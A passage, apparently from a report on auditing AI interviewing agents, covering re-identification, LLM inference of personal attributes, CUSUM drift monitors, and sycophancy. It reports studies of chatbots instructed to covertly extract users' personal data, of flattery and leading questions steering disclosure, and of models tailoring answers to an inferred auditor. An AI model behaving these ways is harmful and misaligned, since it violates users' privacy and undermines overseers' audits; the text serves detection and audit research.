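The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney demonstrated this in the 1990s. A Massachusetts agency had released state employees' medical records without their names but with their dates of birth, sexes and ZIP codes. Sweeney bought the voter register for the city of Cambridge and looked for the state's governor, William Weld. Six voters had his date of birth, three were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code, so she could identify his record. She estimated that the same three facts would identify 87% of Americans, or about half if the town replaced the ZIP code. Philippe Golle later estimated the first figure at 63%.

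In a town of 40,000 people, about 250 might share the user's sex and year of birth, but on average fewer than one other would also share her exact date of birth. The agent could avoid the problem by asking only whether she is over 18 and which region she lives in.

Answers can also reveal a trait that nobody asked about. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), someone complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where such turns are common. The researchers tested nine models on comments from 520 Reddit users, asking for eight attributes, including location, age and income. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' labels about 85% of the time. After commercial software had removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still got the location right in about 55% of cases, down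 from 86%.

Staab and colleagues also built a chatbot that posed as an engaging conversational partner while secretly trying to find out where the user lived, their age and their sex. In each round it wrote a private note of what it had worked out so far, then a friendly message meant to narrow down the rest. It held 224 conversations with simulated users based on 20 profiles and instructed not to reveal these facts. It guessed correctly 59% of the time overall, with 60% for location, 50% for age and 68% for sex. The result for sex is the least impressive, since random guessing would be right about half the time. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users because the researchers thought it unethical to try this on real people.

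Later work suggests that a chatbot can expose a user's personal information without having a hidden task. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) simulated 240 conversations between a supportive chatbot and users based on a US health survey. The simulated users treated personal information as private by default. A separate model then read each transcript and tried to infer 21 attributes. Its first guesses were right for 33% of the attributes on average, or about seven per conversation, and this rose to 41% with three guesses. All but one conversation exposed a sensitive mental health attribute, which is not surprising when the user has come to talk about their mental health. The demographic results are more telling. The model correctly inferred the user's age in 41% of conversations and their marital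 status in 42%.

Longer conversations exposed only slightly more about the user. Length explained about 4% of the variation in how many attributes the model inferred, and about 6% in a set of real counselling transcripts. Much of the exposure therefore happens early, and an agent can expose a user without drifting from its stated purpose.

An auditor needs a separate check for what a user's answers reveal in combination. After each answer, the auditor can have a model guess the user's attributes and compare its correct guesses with the facts the purpose requires. If the model can name the user's employer after the ninth answer, the auditor can look for the questions that elicited the clues. The auditor may need more than one transcript, because *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites evidence that such leakage builds up over repeated interactions.

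Judging messages one at a time can also lead to the wrong choice of how to protect private information. When Xiao and colleagues scored only the first reply, omitting a private fact looked safest. Over a conversation with two follow-up questions, replacing the fact with a plausible substitute worked better, with leakage rising by only 3.9 percentage points. A user could also give the insomnia agent a substitute, though a false answer about medication would be dangerous.

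### Who changed the subject

Drift is gradual, as when the insomnia agent moves from worry to work to salary. If the agent asks about bedtime and then asks "What do you earn?", the change is sudden, and a check on single questions should catch it. In a third case, the user changes the subject herself, for example by asking about early retirement, and the agent asks about her income in order to help.

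To tell these cases apart, an auditor can list each new topic and record who raised it first. A topic that first appears in the user's answer to the agent's question counts as raised by the agent. Listing specific facts as well as broad topics also helps, because a user can mention work without naming her employer.

| New topic | How it came up | Attribute to |
|---|---|---|
| Work | User says it keeps her awake | User |
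| Employer's name | Agent asks a follow-up | Agent |
| Debts | User answers "And how are things financially?" | Agent |
| Early retirement | User asks for advice | User |
| Partner's salary | Agent asks after the talk has returned to sleep | Agent |

The method is weakest when the agent steers without naming a topic. If it asks "What else is on your mind?" and a user mentions her debts, she appears to have chosen that subject herself. One such exchange is little evidence of steering. But if users bring up money much more often with this agent than with similar ones, its open questions are probably leading them to the subject.

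Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2025), in *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations*, separate the two speakers in a similar way. They studied 400 simulated LinkedIn-style conversations in which one person approaches another about a job, grant or interview and often eventually asks for personal details. Their detector examines only the messages of the person who started the conversation and looks for the point where the requests begin.

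They then asked nine language models whether each shift was fraudulent or legitimate. The models recognised 62–99% of the fraudulent shifts but at most half of the legitimate ones, and three recognised no legitimate shifts at all. An LLM judge that reads a whole transcript may therefore treat an ordinary request for an email address as an attack. A record of who raised a topic is easier to check than a model's opinion of why they raised it.

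### How often agents leave their instructions

The best evidence from real users comes from *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 people talked to a voice agent designed for people aged 65 and over. There were six types of session, each with written instructions for the agent. In the two health check-ins, for example, the instructions allowed follow-up questions only about a symptom's frequency, duration, severity, timing and effect on daily life.

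A language model labelled 455 of the agent's 4,338 turns, or 10.5%, as departures from the instructions. These departures were concentrated in 160 of the 449 sessions analysed. In five of the six session types, they were rare at the start and more common later. The rise was clearest in the session on physical wellness, from 3% of turns in the first tenth of the conversation to 38% about two-thirds of the way through.

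These figures are a rough guide to off-purpose questions. The most common departure was doing something the session did not allow, such as giving advice during an assessment. The researchers also treat the labels as exploratory because they matched human judgments less well than the study's other measures did. The rate also depends on how narrow the instructions are. In the session with the fewest departures, an estimated 0.4% of turns, people reminisced about their lives, so almost any personal question was allowed.

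Counselling may be especially prone to drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three open models to see how far they moved from their usual character as an assistant. They moved away most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and stayed stable in conversations about coding. The study measured changes in the models' character, so it can't show whether their questions became more intrusive.

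Users can also cause an agent to drift. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 50 simulated patients press three models for reassurance over as many as 20 turns. The models first overstepped a boundary at turn 9.21 on average, usually by promising that everything would be fine. When the patients adapted their pressure to the model's last reply, the average was turn 4.64. An auditor tracking who raised each topic would attribute much of this drift to the patient.

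A long conversation can go wrong while sounding normal. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), three models tracked budgets, stock and similar records over 100 turns. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within some 20 turns. The one model with complete measurements gave replies that stayed about as coherent but became more alike. A monitor that checked only for coherence would have missed the failure. The models were fairly weak, and newer ones may stay accurate for longer.

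The models stayed far more accurate when each message came with a correct summary of the current state instead of the whole conversation. For an interviewing agent, the equivalent would be a list of the facts it needs, with the ones it already has crossed off. Reminders may also help. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), models playing an assigned character lost a median of 21 points on an adherence scale during a conversation, but only 6.9 points when they received specific corrections as they strayed.

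### Adding up weak evidence

Because drift consists of small steps, a detector has to add up evidence that is weak at each one. The standard method is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for monitoring industrial production. For each question t, a judge gives an irrelevance score x_t from 0 (clearly serves the purpose) to 1 (clearly doesn't). The running total is

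S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

The total starts at 0 and never falls below it. The detector subtracts an allowance, k, from every score before adding it to the total, so the small scores of a normal conversation don't accumulate. It raises an alarm when the total passes a chosen level. In this invented run, k is 0.3 and the alarm level is 0.7.

| Question | Subject | Irrelevance x_t | Running total S_t |
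|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bedtime | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Caffeine | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | Snoring | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | Worries at work | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | Job title | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 6 | Employer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | Working relationships | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The alarm comes at the seventh question, though no single score reaches 0.7. The total was last 0 after the third question, so the drift probably began with the fourth. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies CUSUM to the text of single prompts and uses the same rule to estimate where a change began.

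A brief digression doesn't raise an alarm. If one question scores 0.6 and the next two score 0.1, the total rises to 0.3 and then returns to 0. Auditors often set k halfway between the average score of normal questions and the average they want to detect. In this run those averages are about 0.13 and 0.5, so k is about 0.3. The auditor then runs the detector on conversations known to be harmless and sets the alarm at a level that few of them exceed. A lower level catches drift earlier but raises more false alarms.

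CUSUM can miss two kinds of over-collection. An agent whose questions all score 0.3 never raises the total, however many it asks. The questions about date of birth, sex and town would each score close to 0, so their sum would too. And if the judge compares each question with anything other than the user's current request, the detector will mistake the user's change of subject for drift by the agent.

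*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to dialogue, but to detect users who gradually lead a model towards harmful content, not agents whose questions drift. It estimates the risk at each turn, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and keeps a running total of the excess. When the total is ambiguous, it also simulates how the conversation might continue. On three benchmarks it raised the alarm 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied, with false alarms in 7–8% of harmless cases. Five tools that judged each turn separately gave their warnings, on average, after the model had complied. SafeDream uses the model's internal activity, so an auditor who has only a transcript couldn't copy the method directly.

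Şenol tried CUSUM and four other detectors on the 100-turn conversations and found that one conversation was usually too short to reveal a change. In simulations, a detector that watched a single conversation caught 80% of changes only when accuracy dropped by about 50 percentage points. With six conversations pooled turn by turn, it could detect a drop of 20 points, and with 18, a drop of 10. An interview with about 30 questions, like those of Guven and colleagues, gives a detector even less data. An operator will therefore get better results by pooling many conversations with the same agent and averaging the scores separately for the tenth question, the eleventh and so on.

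*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this family of methods for monitoring language models in general and notes that each score may depend on what came before. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used CUSUM to test whether an agent's questions still fit its stated purpose.

Any such detector also needs a standard for what is normal. The beginning of the same conversation is a poor one. The decline that Şenol measured began almost at once, before the detectors had anything normal to compare it with. When Şenol and colleagues compared each message with recent messages in the same conversation, their detector raised an alarm in 99% of the conversations that contained no request for personal information. When they used normal messages from other conversations instead, false alarms fell to 35%, and the detector located 78% of the first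 requests either exactly or at most two messages late.

### Comparison with a reference agent

An auditor who can run the agent can create a baseline to compare it with. The auditor writes a simulated user with a fixed set of facts, only some of which the stated purpose requires. This user talks to the agent under test, then starts over with a reference agent whose instructions contain only the stated purpose. Because models vary from run to run, the auditor repeats both conversations many times and then compares which facts each agent collected.

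For example, suppose the insomnia agent learns the user's employer in 31 of 50 runs and the reference agent does so in 9 of 50. The difference is 44 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27 to 61. If both agents learn about the user's snoring equally often, the extra questions about work have not made the insomnia agent better at its job. The comparison also accounts for facts the user volunteers, because the same user mentions the same worries to both agents.

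If the audited agent and the reference agent run on the same model, any habit of asking too many questions that the model learned in training affects both and largely cancels out, so a difference between them points to the operator's instructions. To detect the habit itself, the auditor needs a reference agent built on another model, or a list of questions written by experts. A reference agent is an imperfect standard in either case, since the models in Ask2Decide asked many unnecessary questions with no hidden reason to do so.

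Two complete conversations soon diverge, because one different question changes what follows. An auditor can also stop the conversation at a chosen point, give the reference agent the transcript so far and see what it would ask next. This tests a single question more precisely. But if the agent under test has already led the conversation to the user's job, the reference agent may well ask about her employer too, so this method can miss the earlier drift.

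A third variation removes the agent's own messages. In a separate experiment, Şenol gave models 48 maths problems piece by piece, with or without the models' earlier replies. Keeping those replies reduced GPT-4o-mini's success from 90% to 69%. An auditor could give the insomnia agent everything the user has said but none of the agent's own questions. If it no longer asks about salary, its earlier questions probably contributed to the salary question. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, adds a control with filler text of the same length, which helps separate the effect of what was said from the effect of length.

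Ivey and colleagues have done the main part of such a comparison, although they measured interview quality. On each topic, all five AI interviewers interviewed the same 30 simulated participants, and across 12 measures the results had an average correlation of 0.86 with those from real people. Simulating the participants with a 4-billion-parameter model still gave a correlation of 0.83, so the method doesn't need an expensive model.

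### What simulated users get wrong

A simulated user can be convincing and still disclose the wrong things. Experts rated Ivey and colleagues' simulated participants as realistic as the human ones, even though the simulated participants objected aloud to uncomfortable questions more often.

Wang and colleagues' simulated users disclosed about nine attributes per conversation, as did people in real counselling transcripts, but the mix of attributes differed. The reader model found evidence of the user's level of depression in 86% of simulated conversations and 27% of real ones, and of the user's sex in 25% and 86% respectively. Real people reveal facts such as their sex in passing, for instance by mentioning a family role. A comparison using these simulated users could therefore underestimate how much an agent learns about who someone is, the kind of information Sweeney used.

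Simulated users can drift as well. *SPASM* (2026) tests for this by asking a simulated client about their concerns, feelings and motives before the conversation and again at set points during it. An auditor should do the same in a comparison run. If the simulated user becomes more talkative with one agent than with the other, that may partly explain the difference in what the agents learned.

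## Flattery and leading questions

An agent's manner also affects how much a person tells it. "Do you snore?" and "You must snore terribly, don't you?" ask for the same fact, so a test of relevance and necessity would score them the same, even though the second suggests its own answer.

Ivey and colleagues count a question as *leading* if it suggests an expected answer, contains an assumption or otherwise steers the person. An agent can also influence people through *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes excessive mirroring of a user's positive self-image, which includes flattery, from excessive mirroring of their point of view.

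| Manner | What the insomnia agent might write | A more neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Leading question | "Money must be keeping you awake, right?" | "What keeps you awake?" |
| Flattering reply | "It's brave of you to tell me about your partner." | "Thank you." |
| Mirroring | "Your boss does sound unfair. What else has he done?" | "How does this affect your sleep?" |

### How manner changes the subject

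Flattery and leading questions can each take the conversation away from sleep, even if the agent has no hidden aim. A leading question can do this because people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, a habit that survey researchers call *acquiescence*. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10%. Suppose 30% of the agent's users worry about money and say so when asked, and 10% of the others agree only because the question suggests it. Then 37% will say yes, and about one in five of them will have no such worry. The agent will then have an apparent reason to ask everyone who said yes about their debts.

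A question that only checks the agent's understanding can have the same effect. Barari, Sepulvado and colleagues tested survey chatbots that assigned answers to categories and asked respondents to confirm them. These "confirmation probes" are useful when an answer is ambiguous, but they also let respondents accept a category that doesn't fit. If the insomnia agent asks "So it's mainly financial stress?", a tired user may say yes to move on.

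An agent's flattery comes in its replies to the user's answers. If the agent praises the user for mentioning her partner but only acknowledges what she says about caffeine, she may say more about her partner. The agent then bases its next question on that longer answer, and soon it asks for the partner's name.

A mirroring agent follows the user's interests. Wuttke and colleagues deliberately had their interviewer do this, instructing it to prioritize topics respondents raised over the questionnaire and to follow up on them before returning to it. That suits a study of how people think about migration, because the researchers want to learn which considerations come to mind first. Under the same instruction, the insomnia agent would follow a user from her worries to her boss to her pay, and would return to the subject of sleep only when she ran out of things to say.

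### Rules for a neutral interviewer

Wuttke and colleagues also wrote some of the most detailed published rules for keeping an AI interviewer neutral. The interviewer must never express its own views, and its questions must not contain assumptions or value judgments. The prompt's example of a bad question describes a law on skilled immigration with the words "is important for our economy", which the good version leaves out. The interviewer must also avoid evaluative praise such as "That is an important thought". It can say nothing, or use a neutral acknowledgement such as "I understand" or "I have noted that".

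Other rules limit how far it can follow up on the respondent's answers. After each answer, it must consider whether the person has fully answered the question, whether the answer needs clarifying, whether a deeper question would add anything, and whether it has already asked too many follow-ups on the topic. The interview should last no more than ten minutes. An operator of the insomnia agent would need to add a check on whether the next answer could change the advice.

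The trial can't show how well these rules work. Wuttke and colleagues put them only in the longer of two prompts, and their report doesn't compare the two. The 571 people in the final sample rated the interviewer above the midpoint of the scale for politeness, clarity, impartiality and compassion, though somewhat lower for compassion than for the others. Fewer than 1% reported offensive or inappropriate behaviour. But the researchers had assigned 1,039 people to an interview, and the final sample left out those who gave up early or whose interview and survey records could not be matched.

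Ratings of impartiality are also weak evidence of neutrality, because people may not recognise flattery as bias. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants talked to an AI for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives, and those who talked to a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), which reviews such work, notes that participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. An auditor should therefore check an agent's neutrality in the transcripts.

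Even an interviewer with neutral instructions can change what people think. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (2025), Austin, Hohe and colleagues randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to surveys about immigration and tariffs, some with an AI interviewer. They told the AI not to ask leading questions or put words in people's mouths, and to ask at most three follow-ups. People interviewed by the AI gave more reasons, and more specific ones, than people who took the fixed surveys, and were about as satisfied. But those who chose an answer on a scale and then explained it to the AI gave more extreme answers when asked the same question again.

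Having to give reasons may have strengthened people's opinions. The AI's instructions weren't perfectly neutral either, since they asked it to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments. A user who has to explain why work keeps her awake may likewise become more convinced that it does, and say more about work in her next answers.

### Neutral and warm interviewers compared

Few studies directly compare neutral and warm AI interviewers. Tirumala and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers still needed to find out whether AI interviewers can build rapport. The closest test comes from Virtual Incentives, a company that sells rewards for survey participants. Its *AI with personality* describes a test in which 250 people, divided into four groups, answered the same 12 questions about where they choose to live. Only the AI interviewer's manner differed between the groups.

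According to Virtual Incentives' *How AI Surveys with Personality Boost Participant Responses*, participants gave an average of 1,012 words to a neutral interviewer and 1,226 to an empathetic one, 21% more. They gave 1,321 to an "authoritative" interviewer, which was direct and avoided small talk. The company reports the largest gain, 53%, for a humorous interviewer. Warmth may therefore lengthen answers, but the authoritative and humorous styles lengthened them more.

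The company has a commercial interest in the result, and longer answers aren't necessarily deeper or more honest. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared how honestly people answer neutral and warm AI interviewers. Researchers could test this by asking about facts they can check, such as hours of sleep recorded by a wearable device, and seeing which interviewer gets more accurate answers.

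### Sycophancy in models that answer

Researchers have measured sycophancy much more thoroughly in models that answer questions than in models that ask them. The next three studies all concern answering, so they can only suggest how a model might behave as an interviewer.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including abortion, vaccines and free will. A second model played a user who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or was undecided. In some conversations the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion over five turns, and in others the user argued for a side without asking for one. An LLM judge identified the assistant's position from its final message, and the assistant counted as sycophantic on a topic if that position depended on the user's. The median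 rate was 50% when users asked for an opinion and 79% when they argued. Someone who complains about her boss for five turns is also arguing for a side. If an agent meant to ask about her sleep comes to share her view, it may start asking about her boss instead.

Small changes in wording also affect how often a model agrees with the user. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat or which job to take. Each question was either neutral ("Is Luna the better choice?") or a statement ending in "right?" or "maybe?". The models could answer only yes or no, and Parikh asked about both options in every decision so that a model's own preferences would cancel out. The table gives the average share of answers that agreed with the user.

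| How the user framed the choice | Neutral question | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named one option | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| Named both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Asked whether to go with an option | 71% | 54% | 75% |

The models agreed more when the user sounded unsure. Part of the reason may be that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can be read as claiming only that Luna might be better. Newer models in most families had become less likely to agree with "right?", but they seem to resist that phrase more than they resist pressure to agree. When a user wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

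A user might choose similar wording when asking an interviewing agent what it needs to know. If she writes "You need my salary for this, maybe?" and the agent says yes, it has expanded its purpose by being agreeable. Nobody has tested this directly.

Sycophancy also takes different forms that a single score can hide. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 tests on 11 models. In the main test, a model judged whether an action in a short story was wrong, the user responded, and the model answered again. Some users stated the opposite opinion, while others disputed the answer without stating an opinion of their own. The researchers compared each result with that of an otherwise identical conversation without the user's response.

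GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when the user stated an opinion, but only 5 points more often under a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Model rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. An operator who chose a model by a single sycophancy score might choose one that resists challenges but readily adopts the user's opinions. Models were also swayed far more easily on stories where their own answers had varied from the start. Whether an agent needs a particular fact is often just as uncertain, so a user's views may have the most influence on the questions that are hardest to judge.

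*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides the method easiest to adapt to interviewing. The researchers listed 201 considerations relevant to participants' decisions and used a model to record which of them the AI mentioned in each of 10,019 conversations. They then checked whether the AI favoured considerations that supported the participant's initial preference. Separate ratings covered how much the AI agreed with participants and how much it flattered them. All three measures correlated highly with human ratings.

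An auditor could compare the subjects an agent asks different users about. Suppose two simulated users have the same insomnia symptoms, but one blames stress and the other blames coffee. An agent that asks only the first about work and only the second about caffeine is basing its questions on their theories, and it may miss a symptom they share, such as snoring.

### What a model tells an auditor

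The results on answering questions apply more directly when an auditor questions the agent. If the auditor asks whether it ever requests information it doesn't need, the agent may give the answer the auditor seems to want.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, studied sycophancy in tests of political bias. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, using two political questionnaires and a large set of questions from American opinion surveys. To compare responses to different askers, they used the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most.

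When the asker gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of these questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. By the study's main measure, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that when no asker was named, the models responded as if the asker leaned left. They asked the models to describe the likely asker, and 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. In 75% of cases, the models' responses also identified the answer Democrats favour as the one this person wanted, compared with 87% for the progressive Democrat and 19% for the conservative Republican.

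The evidence that answers depend on the asker is strong, because only the asker's identity changed. The explanation for the uneven shift is less certain. The models' answers were already close to Democrats' on most questions, so they had less room to move left. The researchers also acknowledge that the models' descriptions of the asker may not reflect what produced their answers. Introducing the asker as a university researcher changed the share by no more than five points. That is consistent with the models having assumed an academic all along, but also with the label having no effect.

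### Controls for an audit of questioning

An audit of an agent's questions faces the same problem, because an agent that infers it is being tested may ask only for what it needs. The auditor should therefore watch the agent interview people instead of asking it to describe its habits. The prompts should be neutral. Leaving out the word "audit" is not enough, because the models in the political study drew conclusions from the format alone. A simulated user should write the way real users do, with incomplete answers and occasional changes of subject, and should not mention privacy unless the test is about privacy.

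The auditor should also vary the persona while keeping the facts the same. Suppose the insomnia agent asks for the employer's name in 5 of 50 conversations with a user who mentions that she tests chatbots, and in 20 of 50 with a user who doesn't. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 46. The overall rate of 25% would describe neither group, so the auditor should report each persona's rate separately. Other useful personas include a lonely user, a deferential one and an argumentative one.

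Whoever scores the questions shouldn't know which agent asked them, which persona it was talking to, or what the auditor expects to find. It would also help to remove praise and sympathy from the agent's messages before judging whether its questions are necessary, because a kind message may make an unnecessary question seem more reasonable.

An LLM judge may also be biased toward answering "no". Braun tested five models on legal texts in English, German and Polish to see whether they share people's tendency to agree. In English, they tended to say "no" regardless of what it meant. GPT-4o chose the first of two named options 63% of the time, but said yes only 37% of the time when Braun turned that option into a yes-or-no question. A judge with this habit would flag too many questions if asked "Is this question necessary?" and too few if asked "Is this question off-purpose?" Naming both options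 in the prompt avoids this bias, and swapping their order in half the cases balances any preference for the first. Braun tested older models, so an auditor should check whether the current judge has the same habit.

The same finding is a problem for tests that use simulated users. If people tend to accept leading questions and models tend to reject them, these tests will underestimate how often leading questions produce false answers.

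### Whether counselling can be neutral

Strict neutrality has an obvious drawback in counselling. If a user tells the insomnia agent that she has thought about killing herself, "I have noted that" is a terrible reply. Less serious conversations also need some warmth, because a person who feels ignored may leave before mentioning an important symptom. Ivey and colleagues point out that even in research, some styles of interviewing use leading questions deliberately.

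Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote replies to people's problems at five levels of validation. Trust and perceived competence rose with validation up to a point and then fell, so a counselling agent can be too cold or too flattering. The rules for a survey interviewer are probably too strict for a counselling agent.

The usual reply to the objection is that an auditor can score empathy separately from requests for information. Ivey and colleagues already do something similar, using one LLM judge for messages that offer support or build rapport and another for leading questions. The support judge's ratings matched the median human rating about as closely as the human raters matched each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 against 0.68). "That sounds exhausting. How long has it been going on?" would count as supportive but not leading,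 and a third score could record whether the agent needs the answer. An operator could then reduce unnecessary questions without making the agent colder.

An agent's warmth and its questions can have a combined effect even when they are scored separately. If people say more to an empathetic interviewer, a warm agent will collect more information than a neutral one that asks the same questions. In a trial described in the next section, people found empathetic chatbots fairly benign even when the chatbots were built to extract personal data. An auditor should therefore also count the unneeded facts that users volunteer and check whether the agent follows up on them.

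The timing of the agent's warmth can help too. If the agent praises or thanks the user after 60% of her answers about money and her partner but only 20% of her answers about sleep, it may be rewarding disclosure, whether or not anyone intended that. Some of the difference could be ordinary sympathy, since money and relationships are more upsetting than caffeine. Comparing equally distressing answers would help separate the two. If the agent responds as warmly to an account of lying awake in despair as to one about debt, its warmth isn't steering her away from the subject of sleep.

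## Whether the people being questioned notice

Users don't reliably notice off-purpose questions, even though they see every question and know what they came for, so an operator can't rely on complaints to find these questions. A user can judge only *perceived relevance*, which is how well a question seems to her to fit the conversation. Someone seeking sleep advice doesn't know what good advice depends on, so she may misjudge whether a question is actually relevant and whether the agent needs the answer.

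Here is how complaints might work as a detector for four of the insomnia agent's questions.

| Question | Does the advice need the answer? | How it may seem to her | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you snore?" | Yes | Relevant | Rightly no complaint |
| "What do you earn?", straight after caffeine | No | Irrelevant | Correct complaint |
| "Do you use cocaine?" | Yes | Irrelevant and insulting | False alarm |
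| "Who do you work for?", after she complains about work | No | Relevant | Missed |

The missed question is typical of drift. Two experiments have tested how people react to chatbots that secretly try to collect personal information.

### A trial of twelve chatbots

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, with 40 to 45 people for each. The researchers made the chatbots by combining four strategies with three open models: Mistral 7B and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Three of the strategies, which can be called direct, benefit-first and empathetic, included an instruction to collect data, while the benign strategy did not.

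The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They could talk about anything they liked and knew only that the study was about their experience of a chatbot. Afterwards, the researchers explained the real aim and let them withdraw their data. Six hundred people finished, but the researchers excluded 98 who failed attention checks, hardly talked to the bot or gave the same answer throughout the questionnaire.

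A language model called NuExtract counted the disclosures, using a list of 103 types of personal information. One researcher coded 60 of the conversations by hand, and the results agreed closely with NuExtract's (a kappa of 0.818). Agreement with Microsoft's Presidio, an older tool, was only 0.32. Because only one person coded the conversations, we don't know how well two people would have agreed. Zhan and colleagues also point out that they needed the counts to compare bots, not to establish absolute numbers.

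All three data-collecting strategies obtained significantly more personal information than the benign one, whose counts were mostly close to zero. The direct and benefit-first bots obtained similar amounts, and the empathetic bot obtained less. The researchers had expected the benefit-first bot to obtain the most, but the two behaved alike because the direct bot, without being told to, often helped people before asking for data.

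Participants most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed health conditions and income less often. They revealed more to the largest model than to the two small ones, but their opinions of the bots hardly differed between models.

### What the participants noticed

After the conversation, participants rated the bot on five-point scales. Compared with people who had talked to the benign or empathetic bot, those who had talked to the direct or benefit-first bot felt that it asked for more personal data, and that its questions were less relevant and less justified. They also saw a greater risk to their privacy.

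People rated the empathetic bot's questions as relevant and justified as the benign bot's, with no significant difference on either scale. They also trusted the two bots about equally. Yet the empathetic bot asked for personal data about as often as the direct and benefit-first bots did. The ratings therefore depended more on the bot's manner than on how often it asked. José Such, one of the researchers, likewise said in UPV's *Beware of IA chatbots!* (2025) that users notice strange questions under some strategies but not under the social ones.

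The lack of a difference is weaker evidence than it may seem. Zhan and colleagues chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small one. In 84.9% of its conversations, the benign bot rarely asked for personal data. Its participants may have been rating a few harmless questions, while the empathetic bot's participants were rating many personal ones they found acceptable.

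Timing also affected how people judged a question. Participants who felt uncomfortable with the direct and benefit-first bots generally wanted the bot to deal with their main concern before asking follow-up questions. Timing would not change an auditor's verdict on whether a question was necessary.

Noticing did not stop people from answering, since the two bots that aroused the most suspicion also collected the most data. Some people lied to protect themselves instead. Those who talked to the direct and benefit-first bots were more likely to report giving false or incomplete information, and the researchers checked some of these reports against demographic details Prolific already had. Among the people whose answers could be checked, 40 of the 41 who said they had lied had done so, and 17 of the 20 who said they had told the truth had.

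Of the 40 confirmed cases of false data, 33 came from the direct and benefit-first bots, four from the empathetic bot and three from the benign one. The benign bot's number is low partly because it asked so little. That doesn't explain the empathetic bot's low number, so its smaller collection of data was probably more accurate.

False answers could signal that users distrust a question, but operators can seldom check whether an answer is true. A user who lies to the insomnia agent about her medication may also get dangerous advice.

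### The web form and the "12.5 times"

Zhan and colleagues also compared the bots with an ordinary web form. They recruited another 50 people and offered them a more personalised chat if they first filled in optional details, such as age, income, religion and number of children. Only 12 (24%) gave any information. Three filled in every field, and all three gave false details.

By comparison, 39 of 40 people (97.5%) disclosed something to the benefit-first bot on the largest model, as did 40 of 43 (93%) with the empathetic bot on the same model. The researchers chose these two bots because they had been the most successful, so "over 90%" doesn't describe all the data-collecting bots. Both bots also drew much fuller answers than the form did. The form's open question produced remarks such as "I like country music", whereas someone who asked the empathetic bot for honeymoon advice wrote that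 the couple had met as teenagers and that a parent opposed the marriage.

With 50 people, the form's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%, still far below the bots' rates. Some of the gap may come from how easy it was to decline. The form showed all its questions at once, stated that they were optional and had a button for continuing without answering. A chatbot reveals its questions one at a time, and declining one means writing a refusal. Zhan and colleagues also contrast the 6% of people who completed the whole form with the 84% and 88% of questions that people answered on average for the two bots. These figures measure different things, since someone who answers most questions may still skip one.

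King's College London gave a more dramatic figure in its press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), announcing that malicious chatbots can lead people to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information. The press release doesn't include the calculation, and the figure isn't in the paper or the slides from Zhan and colleagues' conference talk, so it can't be traced beyond the press release.

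A ratio is a poor summary of this result because the benign bot's counts were so close to zero. Suppose a data-collecting bot obtains 10 items per conversation. If the benign bot obtains 1.2 items instead of 0.8, the ratio falls by a third, from 12.5 to 8.3.

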